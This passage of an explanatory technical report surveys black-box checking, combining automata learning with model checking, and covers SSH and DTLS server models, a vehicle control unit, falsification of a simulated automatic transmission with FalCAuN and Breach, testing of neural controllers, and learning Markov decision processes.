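| Working through candidates | 1,731 | 170 minutes |
| Combination | 0.4 million | 2 minutes |

On the data system, the combination needed as many tests as the W-method without redundant orders, and working through the candidates alone took too long to finish.

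The combination was the fastest method for the cache protocol because these tests took almost no time. If each test took one second on a real device, the W-method would run for about 530 days and the combination for almost five. Working through the candidates would take about half an hour of testing plus most of the 170 minutes of computation, so it would be faster than the combination on the device, even though it was slower in the experiment.

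## What has it found in protocol and vehicle software?

The systems in this section are conventional software, not machine-learned, but their testers treated them as black boxes. In most of these studies, the testers ran the model checker only on the final model, so the results show which faults learning and model checking can find together, but not how much checking the intermediate models helps.

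### From encrypted packets to a few symbols

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers over an insecure network. The client and server first agree on encryption keys, then the client proves its identity and opens a channel, for example for a terminal. In *Model Learning and Model Checking of SSH Implementations*, Fiterău-Broştean, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) learned models of the SSH servers OpenSSH, Bitvise and DropBear.

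A learner cannot use the raw network packets. The client and server choose new secret values for each session, so the same request looks different every time and the server would not appear deterministic. The adapter solves this by doing the cryptography itself and exchanging only symbols with the learner. At the start of a session it works roughly like this:

1. The learner chooses the input KEX30. The adapter turns it into a real message that begins a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a procedure by which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read.
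2. The server replies with its half of the exchange. The adapter saves the resulting keys and passes only the symbol KEX31 to the learner.
3. When the server sends NEWKEYS, the adapter starts to use the saved keys.

To log in, the learner chooses between symbols such as "valid key" and "invalid key", and the adapter supplies the user name and the key itself. Of the 21 inputs, nine are for the first stage, five for the second and seven for the third.

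Such an adapter has to do most of what an SSH client does, so the 2017 study adapted Paramiko, an existing SSH implementation in Python, rather than writing one from scratch. The study kept the code that builds and encrypts packets, and replaced the code that decides which packet to send next with instructions from the learner.

### What the adapter hides

A server that generates predictable keys produces the same symbols as a secure one, so the learner cannot distinguish them. The study deliberately left out this difference because it was looking for mistakes in the order of messages, not in the cryptography. It left out other behaviour because the learner could not have handled it.

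A client may open many channels at once, and a model would need a separate state for each possible number of open channels. The adapter therefore allows only one. If the learner tries to open a second, the adapter replies "maximum reached" without contacting the server, so no query would reveal a bug that crashed the server whenever a client opened a second channel.

Some servers also store requests that arrive while the two sides are renewing their keys, and answer them all at once afterwards. Every sequence of stored requests then produces a different combined answer, so the learner would never finish. The adapter therefore replaces the combined answer with the single symbol "buffered".

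Timing caused the most trouble, because some servers behaved unexpectedly when two inputs arrived in quick succession, and the adapter sometimes stopped waiting before an answer came. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues stored all observations in a database, which gave a warning whenever a new answer contradicted an old one. They checked each warning by hand and adjusted the waiting times until the server behaved deterministically. This made learning possible, but it also hid any fault that appears only when messages arrive close together, which an attacker could trigger by sending messages quickly.

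The adapter also makes the models larger, because its own replies, such as "maximum reached", add states unrelated to the server. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues acknowledge that because they never defined the adapter formally, the model checker's results do not fully carry over to the real servers.

### Three SSH servers and their standard

The requirements came from the SSH standards, and most of them were LTL formulas. Two concern security. The server must not offer its login service before the key exchange is complete, and it must not open a channel for a client that has not logged in. All three models satisfied both. (For Bitvise, the second requirement needed a small change because the server could delay its confirmation of a login. The formula used the client's valid credentials as the sign of a login instead.)

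The violations concerned less critical rules:

| Server | Inputs | States | Departures from the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH 6.9p1-2 | 21 | 31 | Refuses to renew keys before login; answers login requests after a successful login |
| Bitvise 7.23 | 12 | 65 | Does not allow key renewal both before and after login; answers login requests after a successful login |
| DropBear v2014.65 | 12 | 29 | Answers a request to close a channel with "end of data" |

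The SSH standard recommends ignoring further login requests after a successful login, but OpenSSH and Bitvise reply that they do not support the message. Whether that is a fault is debatable. DropBear breaks a stricter rule, that a server must answer a "close" with a "close". None of these violations lets an attacker in.

Renewing the keys should leave the session in the same state as before. This requirement could not be written in LTL, which cannot express that two states are equivalent, so Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues wrote a script that compares the states before and after renewal in the learned model. In OpenSSH, the two states differ because the server answers certain misplaced messages with an error before the first renewal and ignores them afterwards. A tester without a model would have had to guess which messages to try.

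The verdict on the two security requirements depends on the conformance tests. The last round tried every middle section of two inputs. According to the 2017 study, this means a model is correct unless the server has at least two more states than the model. For OpenSSH, that would be at least 33 states, and nobody has shown that the server has fewer.

The model checker ran only on the final models, so it did not check the first 14 of the 15 hypotheses the learner built for Bitvise.

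The 2017 study treated OpenSSH as a black box even though its source code is public, which made the requirements easier to reuse. Udrea, Lumezanu and Foster had analysed the source code of two SSH implementations, and they had to adapt their rules to each one because the rules referred to particular routines. The learned models all use the same message symbols, so the 2017 study needed only small adjustments to its requirements. Because black-box testing doesn't need source code, the study could also include Bitvise, which is proprietary.

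### Looking for known kinds of fault

In 2023, Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues described faults directly as automata and searched for them in three SSH servers, nine DTLS servers and nine DTLS clients. DTLS is designed for networks that can lose or reorder messages. The DTLS adapter came from DTLS-Fuzzer, an existing learning tool. Its inputs are application data, alerts and the messages of the handshake, the exchange that sets up a connection.

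A DTLS server can ask the client to identify itself. The client then sends a certificate, a message for the key exchange, and a signature called CertificateVerify. The signature is essential, because a certificate is public and only its owner can produce the matching signature. Four of the automata in the study describe servers that complete the handshake although

- the client sent no certificate;
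- the client sent a certificate but no signature;
- the key-exchange message came before the certificate;
- the signature came before the key-exchange message.

The first two are serious vulnerabilities. The second allows an attacker to log in with somebody else's certificate. The last two violate the prescribed order.

The learned model of a server from JSSE, a Java security library, contained all four faults. The learner had run for two days without finishing, and its latest hypothesis had 124 states. OpenSSL servers took five to six hours and had 14 to 22 states, depending on whether they required a certificate. An unfinished model can be enough to find faults, because the tool automatically tries each predicted fault on the real server. In earlier LTL-based studies of SSH and other protocols, researchers tried violations by hand or not at all.

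The 2023 study checked only the model it had when learning stopped, although Pellen and colleagues describe these checks as taking place during learning.

Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues first applied the search to models from earlier work on SSH and DTLS servers. It found every fault the earlier researchers had reported, in most cases within seconds. It also found new faults in the same implementations, and they found two new vulnerabilities. People inspecting the models by eye had already described some of the new faults in one server but overlooked them in another, so even a correct model is of limited use unless someone checks it for the right properties.

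The questions come from the protocol's standard, faults reported in other implementations, and common sense. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues had no list of earlier faults for DTLS clients, so they began with one large automaton of the permitted message order. When it revealed a violation, they wrote a small automaton for that kind of fault. The violations fell into four groups: a required message is missing, arrives too early, or arrives more than once, or a message appears that should not be there.

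The number of faults found also depends on the list of requirements, which makes studies difficult to compare. In the benchmarks of Pellen and colleagues, the newer SSH servers have more faults than the older ones, but they were checked against a different list, so the difference does not show that the software got worse.

Some researchers avoid writing requirements by learning models of several implementations and comparing them. They have done this for the 4G mobile network and for QUIC, a newer internet protocol, among others. Every difference is a possible fault, but someone has to decide which implementation is wrong, or whether the standard permits both. The comparison misses any mistake that all the implementations share.

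### A vehicle control unit that accepts a wrong key

An electronic control unit is a small computer that controls part of a vehicle. A workshop can communicate with it through a protocol called Unified Diagnostic Services (UDS), for example to read its memory or install new firmware. Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025), in *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, tested a large European supplier's control unit in a Chinese manufacturer's car. The inputs included switching diagnostic sessions, requesting access, sending a correct or wrong key, reading memory and requesting a firmware download. The learned model had eight states.

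Marksteiner and colleagues state four general requirements and use a table to translate them for each protocol, which avoids writing new requirements each time. The authentication requirement, for instance, is "always ((not authenticated and protected) → no access)". In the table for UDS, "authenticated" becomes true when the control unit accepts a valid key, and false when it rejects a key or the tester switches sessions. A program adds these facts to the states of the learned model so that the model checker can evaluate the formula. An engineer who knows the protocol can write the table without knowing LTL, but nothing checks whether the table is right.

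The four requirements led to verdicts of very different quality:

- **Authentication:** satisfied. The control unit ran a protected routine only after a valid key.
- **Confidentiality:** violated, but this verdict did not come from the model. The testers did not know which parts of the memory needed protection. They based the verdict on the vehicle's internal network, which carries all messages unencrypted.
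- **Privilege levels:** satisfied as far as the testers could tell. They had no access to the higher level, so they could see only that the control unit refused a firmware download at the lower one.
- **Valid keys:** violated. After a successful login, the control unit accepted a wrong key and reported success.

The last fault was already known from earlier work on the same device, so Marksteiner and colleagues did not run the counterexample on the device again. The result shows that the method can recognise a known fault. It found this one only because someone had included "wrong key" among the inputs. With only correct keys, the learner would have produced a smaller model with no violation of this requirement.

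The same four requirements, with a different table, were also used to check the chips in two Austrian passports, one of them expired. The inputs selected and read files, with and without encryption, and some used an old key or an all-zero key. The model had six states and satisfied all four requirements. When the learner used a wrong or old key after logging in, the passport ended the authenticated session.

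Finding no violations is meaningful only if the conformance tests are thorough, and the study used 150 random sequences of 40 to 50 inputs each. A model that is wrong on 1% of such sequences would still pass all 150 tests about 22% of the time. The control unit tests used only 50 sequences, but their main finding was a violation, which the testers could have confirmed with a single run.

An engineer can also restore some of the behaviour that an adapter removes by adding it to the finished model. For example, the engineer can add timeouts by letting any message fail with some probability and return the system to its initial state, then check the requirements again. This helps in exploring what might go wrong, but the engineer has assumed, rather than observed, what happens after a timeout. A violation in the altered model therefore needs a test on the device, like any other prediction.

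In his doctoral thesis, *Formal Methods-Based Security Testing Utilizing Threat Modeling, Automata Learning, and Model Checking* (2025), Marksteiner also uses large language models to derive security requirements from a list of threats. The model checker then checks a learned state machine against those requirements. The software under test is still conventional rather than AI-enabled.

### Why most studies check only the final model

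Marksteiner and colleagues wait for the final model because they test products that are already in use and want to find every violation, whereas a check during learning stops at the first. *Mealy Verifier*, which proposes an alternative to the 2023 method for network protocols, similarly objects that model checking itself is designed to show a single violation, which gives a limited understanding of what is wrong.

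The first argument is only partly convincing, because a loop like that of Pellen and colleagues continues checking the other requirements after it finds a violation. A complete model is better only for finding further violations of the same requirement, and a tester can check during learning and then search the final model for those. The order hardly matters for an eight-state control unit, but waiting for a complete model of the JSSE server could have meant finding nothing.

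Pellen and colleagues name Karl Meinke's work as one of the few applications in which the model checker also examines intermediate hypotheses. Meinke and his colleagues developed a learning-based testing tool called LBTest and applied the approach to electronic control units and to platoons, groups of vehicles that drive closely behind one another under automatic control. Rahman and Eisty include this research among their case studies, a category that covers industrial applications and simplified versions of them.

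In 2018, Khosrowjerdi and Meinke extended the approach to autonomous systems whose requirements concern both space and time. For example, vehicles in a platoon might have to stay at least five metres apart while the first one brakes. SSH and UDS consist of separate messages, which an adapter can translate into symbols one by one. The distance between two vehicles changes continuously, so whoever builds the adapter must also choose how often to measure it and which distances to treat as the same.

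## How does it handle continuous signals in control systems?

A driver can press a car's pedals to any depth, so they raise the same problem as the distances in a platoon. Before a learner can work with such a system, an engineer also has to pick a few input values to represent all the others.

A cyber-physical system combines software with a physical process. Masaki Waga's *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* uses a tool called FalCAuN to apply black-box checking to a standard example, a car with an automatic transmission. The car is simulated in Simulink, a program in which engineers build control systems from connected blocks. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The outputs are the car's speed, the engine's rotation speed and the gear, from 1 to 4. The control logic is conventional and contains no neural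 network.

### From pedals and speeds to symbols

The adapter maps each input symbol to one pedal setting. Waga used four symbols: no pedal, full throttle, full brake, and both at once.

For the outputs, the adapter reports which of the requirement's inequalities hold at each time step. If the requirement is that the speed always stays below 120, there are two output symbols, "below 120" and "120 or more". In *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, Junya Shijubo, Waga and Kohei Suenaga sampled the same simulation once per second. One of their requirements has speed thresholds of 75 and 100, which give three symbols: up to 75, between 75 and 100, and 100 or more. This is the coarsest division that still lets the model checker evaluate the requirement.

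Coarse symbols keep the hypothesis small, but they also hide progress toward a violation. Suppose the requirement is "speed always below 120". Any one input applied after a reset produces "below 120", so L* begins with a one-state hypothesis in which the car never reaches 120. This hypothesis satisfies the requirement, so the model checker finds no counterexample to test on the car. The real car may need many seconds of full throttle to reach 120, and the output stays the same until the last step. The symbols therefore give the learner about as little guidance as a combination lock would, even though the measured speed is rising.

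It is also unclear how many states such a system has. Suppose one sequence of inputs leaves the car at a speed of 61.2 and another at 61.3. These count as the same state only if every continuation produces the same symbols from both, but the slightly faster car might reach 120 one step earlier. There may be no finite machine that matches the car exactly. The learned models can also be large. For one set of nine requirements, Waga's final hypotheses averaged about 1,350 states, compared with 31 for the model of OpenSSH.

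Waga therefore doesn't claim the guarantee that depends on a state bound. According to the paper, the assumption of such a bound does not hold in most applications to cyber-physical systems, and black-box checking is only a testing method there.

### What a pass leaves untested

As with the robot's camera images, even a perfect hypothesis covers only the selected inputs, which here are the four pedal settings. If a fault made the transmission jump back and forth between two gears at 40% throttle, no query would reveal it.

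More symbols would help, but they would also mean more work. With five positions for each pedal, there would be 25 input symbols, so the learner would have to find the target of 25 transitions from every state instead of 4. The number of possible sequences of 30 inputs would rise from about 10^18 to about 10^42. Waga mentions this trade-off between effort and coverage and leaves it for future work.

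The time step creates a second gap. If the adapter reads the speed once per second, the car can exceed 120 for a third of a second between two readings, and the recorded run won't show it. Sampling can also cause false alarms. Suppose the engine must drop below 4,000 revolutions per minute at some moment in every three-second window. If it does so only between readings, the recorded run violates the requirement although the car met it. A tester who finds such a violation should therefore rerun the test with a shorter time step. This isn't necessary for "speed always below 120", because a single reading of 120 or more proves the violation.

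Waga's runs were also limited to 30 steps, so they would miss a fault that appears only in a longer drive. A violation found in the simulation might not occur in a real car, which might behave differently and, because of wind and road conditions, would not respond in exactly the same way every time.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Engineers usually write requirements for control systems in signal temporal logic (STL). STL resembles LTL, but its basic statements are inequalities about signals, such as "speed < 120", and its operators can have time limits. For example, "always[0, 26] (speed < 100)" means that the speed stays below 100 from step 0 to step 26. Standard STL treats time as continuous, but FalCAuN's version counts steps so that an ordinary LTL model checker can check it.

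An STL formula is either true or false for a given run, but it also has a robustness, a number that shows how far the run is from violating it. The robustness at step t follows from the parts of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| y < c | c − y(t) |
| y > c | y(t) − c |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
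| next φ | the robustness of φ at step t + 1 |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ from step t on |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ from step t on |

If an operator has a time limit, only the steps within that limit count. For "φ until ψ", at each step where ψ could end the wait, one takes the smaller of ψ's robustness at that step and φ's lowest robustness up to then. The largest of these values is the formula's robustness.

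Here are two invented runs for "speed always below 120". The margin is 120 minus the speed:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, speed | 0 | 45 | 88 | 112 | 117 | 109 |
| Run A, margin | 120 | 75 | 32 | 8 | **3** | 11 |
| Run B, speed | 0 | 45 | 92 | 118 | 124 | 121 |
| Run B, margin | 120 | 75 | 28 | 2 | **−4** | −1 |

The robustness of "always" is the smallest margin, so run A satisfies the requirement with a robustness of 3, and run B violates it with a robustness of −4. A parked car would have a robustness of 120. The learner's symbols are the same for the parked car and run A, but the robustness shows that run A came much closer to a violation.

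If the robustness value is positive, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the run violates the formula. If it is zero, the run may do either. At a speed of exactly 120, "speed < 120" and "not (speed > 120)" both have robustness 0, but the first is false and the second is true.

A finite run can also continue in different ways, so FalCAuN uses an interval that covers the robustness of every possible continuation. More acceleration could lower run A's robustness, but nothing could raise it above 3. Its interval therefore extends from minus infinity to 3, while run B's extends from minus infinity to −4. If the upper end is negative, as it is for run B, no continuation can repair the violation.

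The usual way to exploit robustness is falsification, in which an optimisation program searches for an input that makes the robustness negative. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs*, describe a version based on simulated annealing. The search starts with a random input signal, changes it slightly and runs the system again. If the robustness falls, the search continues from the new signal. If the robustness rises by Δ, the search accepts the new signal with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases over time. A change that raises the robustness by 2 has a 37% chance of being accepted at T = 2 but less than a 2% chance at T = 0.5. The search can therefore escape a local minimum early on, and later it rarely accepts changes that raise the robustness by much.

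Falsification works directly with real values, without a finite set of symbols. But as Waga points out, the leading methods discard the results of earlier trials, so they start over for each new requirement. This wastes a lot of time when each run is slow, and a simulation of a self-driving car with pedestrians and other traffic typically runs at about real-time speed.

### Equivalence tests with low robustness

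FalCAuN uses robustness in the conformance tests. The hypothesis has already passed the model checker by then, so any run that violates the requirement also exposes an error in the hypothesis. Inputs that bring the system close to a violation are therefore a good place to look for errors.

The search works as follows:

1. FalCAuN creates a population of random input sequences and runs each of them on the system.
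2. If the outputs of any run differ from the hypothesis, it passes that run to the learner and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, it computes the robustness of each run from the real-valued outputs, builds a new population from the sequences with the lowest values, and returns to the comparison.

Waga tried two ways of building the new population. In hill climbing, each sequence produces 60 variants that differ from it in one random position, and the five with the lowest robustness are kept. This is simple but can get stuck when no single change lowers the robustness. The genetic algorithm keeps 150 sequences and also combines parts of different sequences, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

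Robustness gives the search information that the output symbols omit. After a run that reached 117, the search continues from that run, even though the learner received only a sequence of identical outputs.

But this argument doesn't apply if the system satisfies the requirement. In that case, there is no reason to think a run with low robustness is more likely than any other to reveal an error in the hypothesis.

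For a single simple requirement, the learned model may not add anything. If the requirement is "speed always below 120", the one-state model predicts that speed never reaches 120. Only a run that reaches 120 can prove the model wrong, and that run already violates the requirement, so the search amounts to ordinary falsification. The model becomes more useful when there are several thresholds. If the requirements mention both 100 and 120, a run that reaches 100 produces a new output, and the learner can record how to get there and explore further.

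### The comparison with Breach

Waga compared FalCAuN with Breach, an established falsification tool, on twelve sets of requirements for the transmission. Each set contains one formula with different numbers filled in. This reflects a common situation in which engineers know roughly what they want but not the exact threshold. FalCAuN used the four input symbols and sequences of length 30, with TTT as the learner. Each experiment ran ten times. The table gives the average number of requirements for which each method found a violation in six of the sets:

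| Requirement | Size of set | FalCAuN, genetic algorithm | FalCAuN, random tests | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed always stays below a limit | 9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| In third gear, speed is above a limit | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Speed is outside a narrow band at some point in a time window | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Speed stays below one limit until step 26, or is above another at step 28 | 9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
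| Engine speed is below one limit, or above another a step later | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| A gear stays engaged after a change into it | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

The genetic algorithm never found fewer violations on average than Breach. But on the first set, where both found all nine, Breach took 12 minutes on average and the genetic algorithm took 69.

Waga gives two reasons for Breach's difficulties. Breach used the optimiser CMA-ES, which adjusts real-valued inputs and needs the robustness to change as they change. In the third-gear requirement, the robustness hardly changes while the car is in any other gear, so CMA-ES may stop early because it finds no improvement. The requirement about steps 26 and 28 is difficult because the car has to reach a high speed and then brake sharply to violate it, so different parts of the input have to do opposite things.

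FalCAuN had four hours for each set of requirements, while Breach had 15 minutes for each requirement, or 75 minutes for the set of five, 135 for the sets of nine and 180 for the set of twelve. More time might not have helped Breach. It found its two third-gear violations within about 12 seconds, so if CMA-ES stopped because the robustness was flat, a different optimiser would have helped more than a longer run.

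The search spaces also differed. Breach could set the pedals to any value at 30 points in time, while FalCAuN chose from four settings. The larger space is harder to search, but it may contain violations that FalCAuN could never reach. *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait, 2026) describes two separate input rules for that year's edition of a yearly falsification competition: one allows arbitrary piecewise continuous signals, and the other allows only constrained ones. Separate rules make it easier to tell whether a tool is better or merely had an easier space to search.

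FalCAuN's random tests in the table used no guidance from robustness, yet they did almost as well as the genetic algorithm. They did better than hill climbing on the engine-speed set, where it found violations of only 3.3 of the 6 requirements. So robustness can't explain most of the advantage over Breach. The learned model is a more likely explanation. Waga also tried purely random sampling without a model, and it found no violations in the third-gear and gear-change sets and an average of 0.6 in the set about steps 26 and 28. The restriction to four pedal settings may have helped too, but we can't tell how much from this experiment because Breach never ran with the same restriction.

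The result for gear changes needs some caution because the formula, as printed, requires the new gear to be engaged already at the step before the change, so any change into that gear violates it. Breach's nine violations could then simply be one for each combination of three gears and three time limits. Few of the violations in this experiment would be defects in a real car, because a car that can exceed 100 is not faulty. The requirements test how well a tool can steer the simulation into a particular situation.

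The clearest advantage of the learned model appeared when the number of requirements grew. The other six sets all contain the same formula, which limits how fast the car can accelerate, with between 2 and 36 combinations of numbers:

| Size of set | FalCAuN, genetic algorithm | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 min | 3.1 min |
| 4 | 3.2 min | 4.4 min |
| 8 | 4.1 min | 7.7 min |
| 12 | 3.5 min | 10.0 min |
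| 18 | 3.2 min | 12.5 min |
| 36 | 8.0 min | 36.3 min |

Both tools found violations of every requirement in the first five sets and of 31 requirements in the last. Breach's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of requirements, because each search started from scratch. FalCAuN's barely changed up to 18 requirements, because a hypothesis that had led to one violation often led to the others immediately. These violations were easy to find, though, since purely random sampling also found 30 of the 31 in the largest set.

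### Old models and new requirements

If a learned model helps with 18 similar requirements, it might also help with a different one that comes up later. Waga tested this with the ten models that the genetic algorithm had produced for the set of 36. The model checker searched each model for violations of four new formulas, and every predicted violation then ran on the original simulation:

| New requirement | Predicted violations | Confirmed | Average robustness on the simulation |
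|---|---|---|---|
| Speed always below 90 | 10 | 5 | 1.10 |
| Speed below 90 until step 26, or above 40 at step 28 | 4 | 0 | 4.19 |
| Speed below 90 until step 26, or above 50 at step 28 | 10 | 0 | 3.80 |
| Speed below 90 until step 26, or above 60 at step 28 | 10 | 0 | 3.24 |

Only half of the predictions for the first requirement were right, and none of the 24 predictions for the other three were. Black-box checking had concentrated on the behaviour that mattered for the old requirements, and the models were inaccurate elsewhere.

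The wrong predictions were close, however. An average robustness of about 3 or 4 means that the car came, on average, within about 3 or 4 units of speed of a violation. Waga suggests starting with such a model and refining it, much as adaptive model checking does after a software update. In the normal loop, the 24 failed predictions would go to the learner to refine the model. The experiment stopped before that step, so it doesn't show how many more runs the loop would have needed.

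The output symbols also restrict reuse. All the limits in the new formulas (40, 50, 60 and 90) had already appeared in the old set, so the old symbols could express them. These models could not have been used to check a requirement about a speed of 100, because they treat 95 and 105 as the same output. The earlier idea that one hypothesis can serve any number of requirements therefore holds for continuous signals only if the engineer knows all the thresholds before learning begins. Otherwise, the engineer must keep the original measurements and translate them again.

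### Stricter requirements as a source of tests

The equivalence tests are the slow part of the loop, even when robustness guides them. The method of Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga reduces the number of rounds. When the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, the model checker looks for violations of a stricter version before the equivalence tests begin.

A requirement ψ is stronger than φ if every run that satisfies ψ also satisfies φ. Shijubo and colleagues automatically generate stronger versions of a requirement by replacing parts of its formula. They replace "or" with "and", "eventually" with "always", or a time limit with a more demanding one. For example, "eventually within ten steps" can become "eventually within five steps", and "always for two steps" can become "always for ten steps".

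One example is the requirement that the speed stays below 100 until step 26, or is above 75 at step 28. To violate it, the car has to reach 100 and then slow to 75 or less in time for step 28. An early hypothesis may include a way to reach 100 but no way to slow down quickly enough, so the model checker finds no violation. If "and" replaces "or", breaking either half is enough for a violation, so the model checker can propose a run that reaches 100.

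The tester tries this run on the system. If the system doesn't violate the stricter version, the counterexample is spurious, and a single simulation has revealed an error in the hypothesis without a round of equivalence tests. If the system does violate the stricter version, that isn't a fault, because the car isn't required to meet it. The loop then drops that version and tries others. Equivalence tests start only when none of the chosen versions leads to a refinement.

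The best stricter version is one that the hypothesis violates and the system satisfies. If a version is too strict, the system violates it as well and the learner gains nothing. Shijubo and colleagues therefore start with the strictest version and halve the distance to the original each time. For example, if a condition must hold from step 2 to just before step 6, the end of the period moves from step 30 to 18, 12, 9 and finally 7.

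They compared this with the ordinary version of FalCAuN on five requirements for the transmission. Each experiment ran 50 times with a limit of four hours:

| Requirement | Time, ordinary | Time, with stricter versions | Simulations, ordinary | Simulations, with stricter versions | Timeouts, ordinary / stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: speed below 100 until step 26, or above 75 at step 28 | 26.7 min | 19.3 min | 9,471 | 6,665 | 0 / 0 |
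| 2: engine speed below 4,770, or above 600 a step later | 78.7 min | 54.9 min | 27,363 | 19,066 | 13 / 5 |
| 3: fourth gear now or within two steps, or engine speed below 4,775 | 17.4 min | 16.4 min | 6,306 | 6,069 | 1 / 1 |
| 4: gear above 2, or below 2 until the speed exceeds 30 | 7.5 min | 2.5 min | 2,324 | 957 | 0 / 0 |
| 5: within three steps, engine speed below 4,000 or speed above 100 | 5.2 min | 4.9 min | 2,003 | 1,785 | 0 / 0 |

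The average time fell by 66% for requirement 4, by about 30% for the first two and by about 5% for the other two. The times varied so much between runs that chance could explain the two small improvements. The benefit for requirement 2 is probably larger than 30%, because the ordinary version failed in 13 of its 50 runs and the new one in only 5, and the averages seem to leave out runs that reached the 240-minute limit. Including the 13 failed runs would have produced a much wider spread than the one reported.

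Shijubo and colleagues attribute the weak result for requirement 3 to its structure. Most of its stricter versions are violated only when the car is in a low gear and the engine speed is high at almost the same moment, which is nearly as hard to achieve as violating the original. Requirement 5 was already easy, so the extra model checking offset most of what the method saved.

These simulations took less than a fifth of a second each. If a run took 30 seconds, as it might in a detailed driving simulator, the ordinary version would need about 79 hours to find a violation of the first requirement, and the stricter versions would need about 23 hours less.

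The method cannot produce a stricter version of "speed always below 120", because the formula contains no "or", "eventually" or time limit to rewrite. A natural stricter version would be "speed always below 100", but this requires changing the threshold, which Shijubo and colleagues list as future work. The output symbols would also need to distinguish speeds below 100 from those above it.

### Controllers with neural networks

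Simulations run more slowly when the controller is a neural network. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which neural controllers took between 4 and 50 times as long to run as classic linear ones. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026), a paper motivated by uncertified neural controllers, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues also identify the computation needed for detailed simulations as a problem for black-box testing.

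Shi and colleagues respond with Synthify, which also builds a simpler substitute, but only for the controller. The substitute is a short program containing one or a few linear controllers, each of which computes the control signal as a weighted sum of measurements. For a self-driving car, it might steer in proportion to the car's angle and its distance from the centre of the road. Running the program takes far less computation than running a large network. Synthify connects the program to the simulated car in place of the network and uses simulated annealing to search for violations.

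Synthify also addresses a weakness of robustness when there are several requirements. In one of the driving examples, the car's heading must stay within 90 degrees and its distance from the centreline below 2 metres. If the car is at 70 degrees and 1.5 metres, the margins are 20 and 0.5, and the robustness of both requirements together is the smaller margin, 0.5. An ordinary search will therefore keep pushing the car sideways and may never test the heading requirement. Synthify instead picks one requirement at a time, usually the most promising one but, with a small probability, one at random.

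Shi and colleagues tested neural controllers directly, which the transmission experiments did not. They compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, a leading falsification tool, on eight control systems whose controllers were trained by deep reinforcement learning. With the same number of trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average. It needed about a thirteenth of the time to find a violation, and its violations covered 137.7% more of the individual requirements.

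Unlike a learned Mealy machine, Synthify's substitute accepts and returns real numbers, so nobody has to choose symbols, and values between two symbols are not lost. However, the tester must be able to replace the controller in the simulation, which is impossible if the whole system is a sealed unit. The substitute is also a linear program, with no states that a model checker could search exhaustively, so Synthify's search can find violations but can never show that the model has none. Because the substitute only approximates the network, the tester has to repeat any violation with the network in place, as in black-box checking.

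As of October 2026, there appears to be no published FalCAuN experiment on a neural controller. Waga's 2024 poster, *FalCAuN*, lists neural network testing as future work. FalCAuN was one of six tools in the 2025 falsification competition, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which Waga co-authored, presents the results. An experiment on a neural controller should be technically possible, because the FalCAuN project page lists Java and Simulink among the supported systems, and a Simulink model can contain a neural network.

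It would have to deal with the gaps between input symbols, which are more serious for a network than for the transmission. If an engineer knows that a conventional control law is a simple formula, and the car behaves well at zero and full throttle, the engineer may have good reason to expect nothing strange at half throttle. The engineer has no such reason with a trained network, which may respond correctly at every pedal setting in the input alphabet and wrongly at a setting between two of them.

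## How can it test systems that behave randomly?

Wind, noisy sensors and lost messages can make a system respond differently to the same inputs. Some programs also draw random numbers on purpose, as most language models do when they choose a word. Basic black-box checking cannot handle such systems because it assumes they are deterministic.

Suppose the connection between the robot's obstacle sensor and its repaired controller loses one message in ten. The controller now beeps whenever it registers an obstacle, so that a tester can notice a loss. If the learner sends "obstacle" after a reset, it usually records "beep" but sometimes "stop". A table cell can hold only one of these answers, and a later run may contradict it. If the learner adds a new state for every contradiction, it will keep adding states that the controller does not have.

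Randomness also makes testing a predicted violation less conclusive. If a deterministic system does not show the violation, the hypothesis must be wrong. But if the hypothesis predicts that the robot moves in front of an obstacle in 10% of runs, one run without a violation is hardly any evidence against it. Any observed violation is still real, though it may be hard to reproduce.

### Markov decision processes

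A Markov decision process (MDP) resembles a Mealy machine, but an input can lead to one of several next states, each with a fixed probability that depends only on the current state and the input. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, give the example of a faulty coffee machine. After a user inserts a coin and presses the button, the machine serves coffee with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it resets without serving any.

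The tester chooses the inputs of an MDP, and chance decides what follows. A strategy is a rule for choosing each input on the basis of everything observed so far. For the robot, the requirement is still that it never moves between an obstacle report and the next "clear". A tester with five inputs per run has the best chance of seeing a violation with this strategy:

1. Send "obstacle". If the controller does not beep, it has missed the message, so send "go" twice to make the robot move.
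2. If the controller beeps, send "clear" and then "obstacle" again. If it does not beep this time, send "go" twice.

The strategy succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A fixed sequence of five inputs succeeds with probability at most 0.1, because its inputs cannot depend on the beep.

The beep also matters for learning, because Tappler and colleagues learn only deterministic MDPs, in which the current state, the input and the observed output together determine the next state. Without the beep, the controller would output "stop" whether or not it had registered the obstacle, and nobody could tell from outside which state it was in. In another of their examples, a protocol has two processes flip coins to reach agreement. Tappler and colleagues had to make the coins visible in the outputs before a deterministic MDP could describe the protocol.

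### Learning probabilities from repeated runs

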